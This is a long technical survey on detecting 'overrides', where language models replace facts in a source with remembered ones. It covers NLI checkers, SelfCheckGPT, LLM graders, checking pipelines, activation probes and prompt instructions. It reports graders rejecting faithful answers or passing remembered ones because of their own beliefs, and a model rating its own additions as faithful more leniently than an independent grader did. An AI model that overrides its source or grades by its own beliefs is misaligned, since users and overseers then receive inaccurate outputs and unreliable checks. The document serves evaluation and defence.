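As Yen points out, this result reflects an easy test more than a strong detector. Every claim contained one of two known years, and the year determined its label, so a simple search for the years would have scored a perfect AUC of 1. The comparison leaves out the paraphrases, inferences and added details that real output also contains. AUC also measures only ranking. A working pipeline needs a cut-off score, and one that suits these claims may not suit others.

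Yen used the years as labels because the same NLI model had helped to assign the main DI-CC labels. Scoring the model against those labels would mostly compare it with itself. If it mistook a real override for a faithful claim, the label would contain the same mistake, and the miss would be scored as correct.

NLI models can miss a one-digit difference, and larger models also have trouble with altered numbers. *NumPert* (2025) changed the numbers in claims and evidence in six ways and found that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable, especially to masked and negative numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a model trained only on unaltered examples lost 83–90% of its accuracy on these two kinds of change. Training on every kind of altered example brought that accuracy close to 100%, but training on a single kind did not carry over to the others. Masked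 and negative numbers are more unusual than a shifted year, so these figures don't show how often a checker would confuse 1903 with 1906, but they are a good reason to keep the string search even when a model also reads the claims.

### Long passages

Many NLI models can't read a whole report at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a common solution. For each summary sentence s, a program finds the K most similar sentences in the source and adds w neighbouring sentences on each side, which gives K snippets d₁ to d_K. A checker M then scores s against each snippet, and the highest score counts:

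score(s) = max M(s, d_k), for k = 1, …, K.

Mujahid and colleagues tested six checkers on summaries of stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. Widening the source snippets from one sentence to five raised AlignScore's average score for legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. Two versions of SummaC, which is built on an NLI model, gained only 0.01 and 0.03. On the legal and story summaries, the checkers generally gave lower scores to broad sentences whose evidence is spread across the document. Scores also changed when GPT-4o reworded a summary without changing its meaning, for example by turning a statement into an equivalent negative. The study shows that the scores are unstable, but it does not show how often the checkers are wrong, because it had no human judgements of these summaries.

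Taking the highest score across snippets can hide an override, because a claim passes if one snippet supports the remembered fact, even when another contradicts it. Recording the strongest contradiction as well as the strongest support would reveal such cases.

Hobbs and Hinson's checking system scored 79.5% in balanced accuracy, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Their system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. It scored 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also differs between these groups.

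Its largest advantage was on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of its component models. In about half of the cases where it was right and that model was wrong, reading the summary one sentence at a time had isolated a single wrong detail. This supports checking claims separately. None of these figures are specific to overrides. Overrides may be easier to catch because they contradict the source outright, or harder because the checker may share the summariser's belief.

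A small model can work well as a checker. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to compare claims with documents, scored higher than GPT-4o on six of the benchmark's eleven datasets and equalled it on two.

### Why repeated samples miss a firm belief

SelfCheckGPT looks for errors without using a source at all. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model asked the same thing several times will repeat what it knows but invent different details when it doesn't know. Their method draws 20 further responses to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares each sentence of the original response with all of them. In one version an NLI model makes the comparison, and the score of sentence r is

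S(r) = (1/N) Σ P(contradiction | r, Sₙ),

where Sₙ is the nth new response and N is 20. A high score means that the responses disagree with the sentence.

The method worked well on its original task, which was finding errors in 238 biographical and encyclopaedic passages that GPT-3 wrote from memory. Of the 1,908 sentences in these passages, 73% contained an error. When the NLI version ranked the sentences by score, its average precision in finding errors was 92.5%, compared with 73% for a random order.

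An override breaks the assumption behind the method. If a model has strongly learned that Curie won in 1903, it will write 1903 in nearly every response, and the score will be low. A 1906 copied correctly from the source also scores low if the model copies it every time. Yen reports an AUC of 0.508 for SelfCheckGPT on decomposer overrides (95% interval 0.453 to 0.564), which is no better than guessing. This figure is less convincing than the explanation, because it comes from an earlier run whose intermediate files were lost and which Yen did not repeat.

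Repeated samples would disagree if the model sometimes restored the old year and sometimes copied the new one. Even then, a checker would need the source to tell which version was faithful. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 responses with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, the correlation between the NLI version's scores and human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The source is always available when checking a summariser or decomposer, so there is little reason to generate the samples.

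### Graders that share the belief

A large language model can also act as the checker, and it handles long or indirect wording better than a small NLI model does. But its own beliefs can sway its verdicts. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with random ones about the same people or things, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Three models of the time were about twice as likely to report entailment when they believed the hypothesis as when they did not. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) adds that this bias does harm only when the model doesn't believe the premise. A checker given a false source is in that position.

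Sun and colleagues found the opposite mistake, in which a grader rejects a faithful answer. One of their passages says that most sudden toothaches can be treated at home, and recommends motor oil and sandpaper. The question is whether a toothache can be treated without a dentist, and the correct answer according to the passage is yes. The tested model repeated the passage, and GPT-4o, the grader, marked its answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The objection is medically sensible, but the grader's task was to compare the answer with the passage.

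To measure the problem, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade the same 50 answers. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and was 0.90 between the two people. If chance agreement were 40%, these values would correspond to agreement on 87% and 94% of answers, a difference of three or four answers in 50. The check shows that the bias exists but is too small to show how common it is. The team also picked the grading prompt that agreed best with people, so other prompts might do worse.

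### Judging against a swapped reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested the same bias on a much larger scale. They took questions from NQ-Open and PopQA (general facts), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They replaced each question's reference answer with a false one, either another answer of the same type from the same collection (a random swap) or a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). They kept only swaps that conflicted with the graders' beliefs.

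GPT-4o then wrote one full-sentence answer to match each reference. One question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and its reference was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A grader that follows the swapped reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". Thirteen models graded every combination of reference and answer. The main measure is the drop in their accuracy when the reference was swapped.

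The table shows results for random swaps on NQ-Open. The last two columns show the two possible mistakes separately, using Lee and colleagues' detailed results.

| Grader | Fall in accuracy (points) | Faithful answers rejected | Remembered answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 73.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 49.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 45.7% | 25.9% |
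| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 25.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 1.8% | 16.4% |

A grader can raise a false alarm by rejecting a faithful answer, or let an override through by accepting a remembered answer that contradicts the reference. GPT-5 almost never rejected faithful answers, but it accepted remembered ones nearly as often as GPT-4o did. It accepted only 2.9% of non-matching answers when it had the original references, so the conflict between reference and memory did affect it. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, which makes it look better at catching overrides than it is.

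The effect was stronger on SciQ, where the facts are stable and widely taught. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 76.9% of the remembered answers there, and GPT-5 accepted 8.2%. Plausible swaps had a smaller effect. On NQ-Open, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.0 points, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 each accepted about 3% of remembered answers. Errors in real documents are usually plausible, so these lower figures are probably closer to what would happen in a pipeline.

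Further tests indicate that the graders' beliefs cause the problem. When the team swapped in an answer that the grader believed, accuracy hardly changed, so the graders could follow an unusual reference when it matched their beliefs. Accuracy fell more when the swapped-in name was a famous person's, and less for facts that change quickly, about which models have weaker beliefs.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. Their results support this for model size, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But the models that reason before answering generally did much better, including GPT-5, the newest in the study. Sun and colleagues suggested that the bias might grow in frontier models, because GPT-5.2 was strongly affected by conflict in their other tests. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a grader, and the GPT-5 results suggest the opposite,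 at least for rejecting faithful answers.

The team tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Judge only by the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
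| Reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Only the direct instruction helped in every column, but much of the problem remained. Step-by-step reasoning improved results on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones. The team read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had appealed to outside knowledge in its written reasoning. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect and then rejected the answer that matched it.

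The study covers short factual questions, and the reference is only an answer with no surrounding text. A summary checker is given a whole passage, which may make it less likely to dismiss the source's version.

### Setting up a grader

The grader needs the source passage. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a grader a human-written reference summary in place of the article, and the grader scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it got with neither text. The reference summary led it to reject correct sentences.

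The grader should also be a different model from the one that wrote the output. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a study of models that fill gaps in databases of facts, DeepSeek-V3 judged 33.7% of its own additions to be strictly faithful, while an independent model accepted 14.1%. The independent model may simply have been stricter, but the gap is large. Using a different model is only a partial safeguard against overrides, because nearly every model has learned the same well-known facts, such as that Confucius was Chinese.

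The pipeline can also have the grader copy the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim before giving a verdict. A program can then check that the quotation is really in the passage and compare the names and numbers in it with those in the claim. Sun and colleagues found that conflict between a text and the model's beliefs had almost no effect on copying, so the quotation is probably more reliable than the verdict, although they did not test this arrangement.

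Models that grade summaries make many mistakes on single sentences, even when the source text doesn't obviously conflict with what they already believe. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model verdicts with one person's labels for 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

### An order of checks and their costs

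It makes sense to run the cheap checks on every claim first, and the expensive ones only on claims that look wrong. The table gives illustrative costs for 100 summaries with ten claims each, assuming the first two checks flag 150 claims and the grader confirms 20.

| Check | Applied to | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare numbers, dates and names | All 1,000 claims | Almost nothing | Find changed values |
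| 2. NLI model or small trained checker, with the claim's own passage | All 1,000 claims | 1,000 runs of a small model | Find changed meanings |
| 3. Large grader from another model family, with the passage | 150 flagged claims | 150 calls to a large model | Remove false alarms |
| 4. Closed-book question to the model that wrote the output, in three wordings | 20 confirmed mismatches | 60 short calls | Separate overrides from misreadings |
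| 5. Human reader | The 20 mismatches and a sample of accepted claims | A few minutes per claim | Correct verdicts and estimate misses |

If a string search finds that a claim's year or name is missing from the passage, the grader should clear the claim only if it can quote words from the passage that support it. Otherwise, a grader with the same belief as the model that wrote the claim could approve what the search had flagged.

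The model runs in the first two steps take little compute. Yen split 176 biographies into claims, labelled the claims and stored the model's activations in 7 to 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card. SelfCheckGPT would need far more compute for the 100 summaries, because it would have to generate 2,000 extra summaries and make 20,000 comparisons.

It is harder to save money on large graders. Hobbs and Hinson used their most expensive model only when two cheaper ones did not both confidently accept a claim. The cheaper pair settled 20% of claims and was right on 98.7% of them, but the expensive model was still needed for the other 80%. They also describe a study in which the combined votes of ten small models cost about 1/64 as much as a frontier model and had balanced accuracy about 2.9 points lower.

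People's time is likely to be the largest expense, because unsupported claims are rare in good output and most flags can therefore be wrong. One of the cheaper models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones. If only 10 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 108. Without the grader in step 3, someone would have to read all 115 flagged claims.

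A team can find out what the whole chain misses by planting overrides in it. The team takes faithful claims from passages with altered years, changes the years in the claims back to the originals, and runs the claims through every step. Because the team knows which claims are wrong, it can count how many each check catches and see whether the grader accepts any that a check had caught.

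## Detecting overrides from the model's internal states

Text checks can find an override only after the model has written it. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can also examine the activations that lead to the output. If the activations differ when a source contradicts the model's memory, a simple classifier could give a warning before the model writes anything. Several studies report high scores for such classifiers on short factual questions. Yen's test on overrides is less encouraging, because classifiers with random weights often did as well.

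### How a linear probe works

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1906". For every token, each of its 28 layers produces a vector h of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe takes one of these vectors and estimates the probability that some label applies, for example that the text contradicts the model's memory:

P(conflict) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

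The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, and w · h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the result, and σ converts it to a probability. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks its examples, so only the direction of w affects it.

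To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, and a program searches for the w and b that make those labels most probable. With 3,584 weights and a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it.

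Researchers also have to choose which token and layer to probe. Many use the last token of the prompt, because attention can carry information there from all the earlier text and the model predicts the first token of its answer from the activations at that position. To choose a layer, they usually fit a separate probe on each one and compare the results.

A probe's training labels determine what it can detect. A conflict probe learns to distinguish prompts that contradict the model's memory from prompts that agree with it. Models often follow a source that contradicts their memory, so using a conflict probe to detect overrides would produce many false alarms. An override probe needs training examples in which the model replaced the source's statement.

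### What a high score can mean

A high score on new examples shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. That information might only reflect something that correlates with the label, such as a certain word or a longer answer, and the model may not use it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "love" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising words.

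A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because it learned the random labels almost as well. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

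A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is memorisation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's chain of reasoning will work when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

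A more basic check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a probe used the activations of a BERT model with random weights to predict whether a film review was positive, and did better than chance. This is possible because even random weights pass on some information about which words a text contains. A probe for overrides could exploit wording in the same way.

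### Signals of conflict in the activations

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) fitted probes on NQ-Swap to distinguish prompts whose passage supported the model's remembered answer from prompts whose passage contradicted it. In both Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B, the probes' AUC rose from the first layer to the middle layers and then declined.

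In their preliminary study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) found that probes on the early layers of Llama3-8B did no better than chance. Accuracy began to improve at around layer 8 and reached about 90% by layer 14 of 32. No question appeared in both the training and test data, and each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

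A probe like this might partly detect awkward writing, since swapped names don't always fit their sentences. But Zhao and colleagues found the same trend in Llama2-7B on passages without clumsy swaps, which ChatGPT wrote for Xie and colleagues' study. Awkward wording is therefore a less likely explanation, though generated passages may have other features that the probe can detect.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted probes that come closer to detecting overrides. Using only prompts where the passage conflicts with what the model believes, these probes predict whether the model will give the passage's answer or its own. They worked best at around layers 16 and 17, slightly later than the conflict probes. In the later layers, activations were more skewed when the model answered from the passage, with a few large values and many small ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first registers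 a conflict and then settles on a source. The order in which the two sets of probes peak fits this account, but it doesn't prove that the later step depends on the earlier one.

Probes can also detect conflicts between parts of the context. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing six types of conflict with consistent versions of the same prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for most types reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts about time and ambiguous names became detectable earliest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to explicit markers in the text. Conflicts that require reasoning or world knowledge became detectable in later layers.

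The same model correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about conflicts over time, even though a probe could easily detect the conflicting evidence. A clear signal in the activations therefore doesn't mean that the model uses it well.

Studies have found signs of conflict at different layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* examines contradictions within a model's memory, which the researchers created by training models on inconsistent biographies. They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as Fouilhé and colleagues did, rather than fitting a probe. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, became less confident in its answer from layer 40 onwards, while a version without the contradictions became more confident. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which covers models that also process images, reports the strongest conflict signals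 at layer 20 in a model with 7 billion parameters and at layer 39 in one with 11 billion. These differences may reflect the type of conflict, the model or the method, so a layer that worked in one study is not a safe default for another.

### Telling memory from source without a conflict

When the source agrees with the model's memory, no check of the text can show which one the model used. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki to train probes for such cases.

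The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and asked each model about them in three ways. If the model recalled a name, they removed it from the passage, so that the model had to complete the text from memory. If the model didn't recall the name, they left it in and removed a different one, so that the model had to copy the name from the passage. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases from a weighted average of the activations across all layers. All the examples from one Wikipedia article went into either the training set or the test set.

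On new articles, the best probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two sources) of 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it. The linear probes also identified the source correctly in 92% to 99% of cases on two outside sets of questions. However, a probe that detected only whether a passage was present would have scored 100% on these sets, because every question in one came with a passage containing the answer and no question in the other had a passage.

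Brink and colleagues therefore tried harder cases. When they paired facts that a model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. But when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's to 0.541, close to guessing. So the linear probe seems to rely partly on whether the answer appears somewhere in the prompt. An override usually introduces a name or year that is absent from the source, and a string search detects that with less computation.

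The linear probe, which was trained without conflicts between the text and the model's memory, scored 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts with such conflicts. An earlier probe trained on conflicts scored 0.64 to 0.76. The linear probe's training therefore transferred fairly well, but its scores are too low for it to be the only check.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* takes another approach to outputs that agree with both memory and source. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with and without each passage and used the difference in activations to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text.

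Yu and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish the source of any single output, because a model may have seen a passage in training and still read it from the prompt. The labels are also doubtful. The paper labels Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen and text from after February 2018 as unseen. But all nine models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and had probably seen much of the newer text too, so the method may be separating older articles from newer ones.

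### A conflict probe meets real overrides

If models override a source while splitting it into claims through the same process that makes them ignore a passage in question answering, a probe trained to detect ignored passages should also detect overrides. Yen tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training a separate probe on each layer with 852 activations from NQ-Swap, all taken at the last token of the prompt. Half came from prompts with a conflict and half from the matching prompts without one. Yen then applied the probes, without further training, to the last token of each claim.

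The simplest comparison is between overrides and faithful claims, but a probe could do well on it by recognising which instruction or type of text had produced a claim. Of the 67 overrides, 62 came from biographies with altered years and only 5 from the vague biographies, which Yen had paired with a different instruction. The faithful claims came from both groups.

To avoid this problem, Yen added a matched control that compares the 108 claims containing the original year with the 62 containing the altered one. All were written under the correcting instruction and are the same type of text, so the two groups differ in whether the model recalled the year or copied it.

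A further comparison, which contains no overrides, tests whether the probe separates faithful claims about altered biographies from faithful claims about vague ones. A high AUC here suggests that the probe responds to the text or instruction. The table shows results for some of the 21 layers Yen tested, and the value that random directions exceeded only 2.5% of the time.

| Layer | Overrides against faithful claims | Matched control: original against altered year | Type of text only | Upper limit for random directions, matched control |
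|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The results at other layers weaken the case that the probe had found a general conflict signal, which the 0.94 and 0.98 at layer 28 would suggest on their own. At layer 11, for example, the AUC for overrides was 0.18, meaning that the probe usually ranked faithful claims above overrides.

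### Why random directions score so well

A null probe shows what score to expect without any relevant signal. Yen drew 1,000 random directions and scored the same claims with each. On the matched control at layer 28, 95% of these directions had an AUC between 0.09 and 0.91. A direction with an AUC of 0.09 separates the groups as well as one with 0.91, but points the other way.

To see how large a gap this implies, suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the two averages are a distance Δ apart. Then

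AUC = Φ(Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.91 requires averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart.

A random direction can show such a gap because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If one direction accounts for most of the variation and the two groups of claims differ along it, nearly every random direction will point slightly towards or away from it, and the large values along that direction will dominate the score. Yen suggests that high-variance directions may explain the result, but did not test this.

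Two standard checks don't show whether training the probe on NQ-Swap added anything. In the first, Yen shuffled the labels of the claims to see how often chance would produce such a high AUC at any layer, and the result was highly significant (p = 0.0005). But that test shows only that the scores are related to the labels, and a random direction with an AUC of 0.91 would pass it too. In the second, Yen generated the claims again and the AUCs barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025 at the layers in the table. Any fixed direction would be similarly stable. To show that the training helped, the probe has to beat other directions.

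Even before any correction for the number of layers, the probe beat the range of random directions at only two layers (18 and 28) for overrides against faithful claims, and at only layer 28 on the matched control. Yen had decided in advance that the probe would have to beat the null probes at half the layers or more to support the claim that most layers carry a transferable signal.

### Correcting for 21 layers

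With 21 layers to choose from, one may stand out by chance. If the layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

For each layer, Yen calculated

p = (1 + n) / (K + 1),

where K is the number of null probes and n is how many of them had an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the real probe's. The Holm correction then sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 21, the next by 20 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

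Yen used three families of random directions, with 2,000 fresh draws from each. The isotropic family favours no direction over another. The other two favour the directions in which real activations vary most, based either on the NQ-Swap training prompts or on the claims themselves. Only layer 28 survived the correction, and only against two of the three families. (The paper's abstract refers to one of two families, but the results section reports three.)

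| How Yen drew the random directions | Adjusted p at layer 28, overrides against faithful claims | Adjusted p at layer 28, matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Following the variation in NQ-Swap activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Following the variation in the claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The claims family is the hardest to beat, partly because the variation among the claims includes the difference between the two groups. Random directions from this family are therefore biased towards the difference the probe is supposed to find. Layer 28 may still have a conflict signal even though the probe fails this test. But a finding that depends on the choice of null probe, at one layer of one model, is not enough to build a detector on.

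Yen also compared the real probe with probes fitted on NQ-Swap with shuffled labels. At four layers, the real probe beat all of the first 30 shuffled-label probes on the matched control. For the corrected test, Yen fitted 100 per layer, which was too few for any layer to reach 0.05. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01, and the correction multiplies this by 21, giving 0.21. The test would need at least 419 shuffled-label probes per layer.

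### Probes fitted directly on the claims

Yen next fitted new probes on the claims themselves and tested them on people absent from the training data. At every layer, these probes separated overrides from faithful claims with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 and scored 0.98 to 1.00 on the matched control. They also scored 1.00 on the comparison where only the type of text differs.

A nearly perfect score is therefore easy to obtain on these claims, even when there is no override to find. A team that trained a detector on similar examples might get an AUC of 0.98 from a detector that picks up features of the test set-up rather than overrides. At almost every layer, the NQ-Swap probe scored far below the probes fitted on the claims. It therefore captured little of the available information, and the direction it learned from question answering was mostly not the one that separates these claims.

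Layer 28 is the exception. One possible reason for its high score is that the probe simply distinguishes recalling from copying. Yen checked this on claims from the vague biographies, comparing 308 that restated the source with 157 that added remembered details without contradicting it. The AUC at layer 28 was 0.665, well below the scores on real overrides. This counts against the explanation, although the claims also differed in content.

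The score also does not depend on whether the claim ends with the year, since the AUC was 0.99 for claims that did and 0.98 for those that didn't. But layer 28 is the last layer, and its activations are rescaled and then used directly to choose the next token. Yen did not test whether the probe was detecting something about that choice instead of a conflict.

Layers are usually chosen by accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap examples, which would have favoured layer 20 over layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82). But layer 20's AUC on the matched control was only 0.63.

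### Two mistakes that can change the result

NQ-Swap examples come in pairs that are almost identical, except that one passage contains a conflict and the other does not. A random split often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then tends to mislabel the test example, because it was trained on a near-copy with the opposite label. At layer 8, this lowered test accuracy to 0.244, well below chance. When Yen kept both members of each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

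In this case the leak lowered the score, which made it easier to notice, but a leak raises the score if near-copies share a label. Several claims about the same person could have this effect, so Yen kept them together when fitting probes on the claims. One version of Yu and colleagues' method has a related weakness. They used the labels of 100 passages to calculate the direction that best separates seen from unseen text, then included those passages among the 250 they scored. This overlap may explain some of that version's advantage, an increase in AUC of 0.024 to 0.144.

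The other mistake is duplicating the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The chat template may insert this token, and the tokenizer may then insert it again. In Yen's first analysis of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the text began with two such tokens, and the AUC was 0.534, close to guessing. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the layer that Yen's procedure selected. Yen ran no null probes for Mistral and so draws no conclusion from the corrected score. Printing the first few tokens of a prompt will reveal the error.

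### Judging a probe result

A reader who comes across a high probe score, or a team that obtains one, can ask the following questions.

1. **What else differs between the two groups?** *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists answer length and passages that contain the answer among the known confounds. A matched control should keep the instruction, type of text and token position the same.
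2. **Did related examples stay together?** All versions of a passage, and all claims about one person, should be on the same side of the split.
3. **Are the results for every layer available?** If only the best layer is, the score needs a correction for the number of layers tried.
4. **How do null probes score on the same examples?** The comparison should include random directions and probes fitted again on shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of probes for a different purpose, found more false alarms when researchers resampled the test items but kept the fitted probe fixed. Comparing the probe with a baseline fitted on half as many examples raised the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.
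5. **How well does a classifier do from the text alone?** If it does nearly as well, the activations add little.
6. **Does the probe work on other data?** The relevant test is on documents and instructions from the pipeline where the team will use it.
7. **Has anyone changed the activations and observed the output?** Without such an experiment, the result shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

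The null probes add little cost. Yen's whole analysis of them took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

### When a probe is worth having

A probe is hard to justify for finding overrides in finished text. Comparing the claim with its source is simpler, and on Yen's matched control an NLI model did at least as well as the best probe. A probe is also tied to the model it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one of three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, fell to nearly random accuracy on the other two. This is unsurprising, because the same position in two models' activations doesn't represent the same thing. Brink and colleagues also expect that retraining a model will often require a new probe.

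A separate open model can solve part of this problem. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an observer model reads text that another model wrote, and the probe uses the observer's activations, so it can check models available only through a commercial service. But probes trained on one benchmark had an AUC of only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries from another, although both benchmarks include summarisation. Their AUC on question answering was much higher, at 0.837 to 0.943.

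The strongest reason to use a probe is to get a warning before the model writes anything. Once the model has read the prompt, the probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, so it adds almost no computation. A pipeline could use the warning to send a document to a human reader or switch to a slower, more careful method. However, the evidence for these early warnings comes mostly from short questions about a single fact. A report contains hundreds of facts, and a signal at the end of the prompt may not show which of them conflicts with the model's memory.

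A probe may also help an auditor who wants to know whether a system uses its documents even when they agree with what the model learned in training. If the auditor can rerun the system, a more direct test is to change the fact in the document and see whether the output changes. A probe is more useful when rerunning is impractical, for example when a team monitors live traffic and stores only the activations. Even then, the team should first test the probe on documents it has altered itself, so that it knows which outputs are overrides.

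## Instructions that keep the model to the source

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to reduce overrides. It works on both commercial and open models, and a team can try a new wording in an afternoon. Evidence suggests that some wordings work better than others, but none of them removes overrides completely.

### Telling the model to use only the text

Li and colleagues tested a short addition to their summarising prompt, instructing the model to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not to use its "interior knowledge". With names altered by the soft method, GPT-4.1's correction rate fell from 5.88% to below 2.5%, and GPT-4o's fell by about half from 5.35%. They report similar effects with the hard method.

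GPT-4.1 originally corrected about 33% of the names its summaries mentioned. If it mentioned as many names with the new prompt, it still corrected up to 14% of them. Li and colleagues call the reductions for the reasoning models o1 and o4-mini significant, but show the new rates only in a chart. Since o4-mini started at 7.65%, its rate would have to fall by two-thirds, to about 2.5%, to match GPT-4.1's new one.

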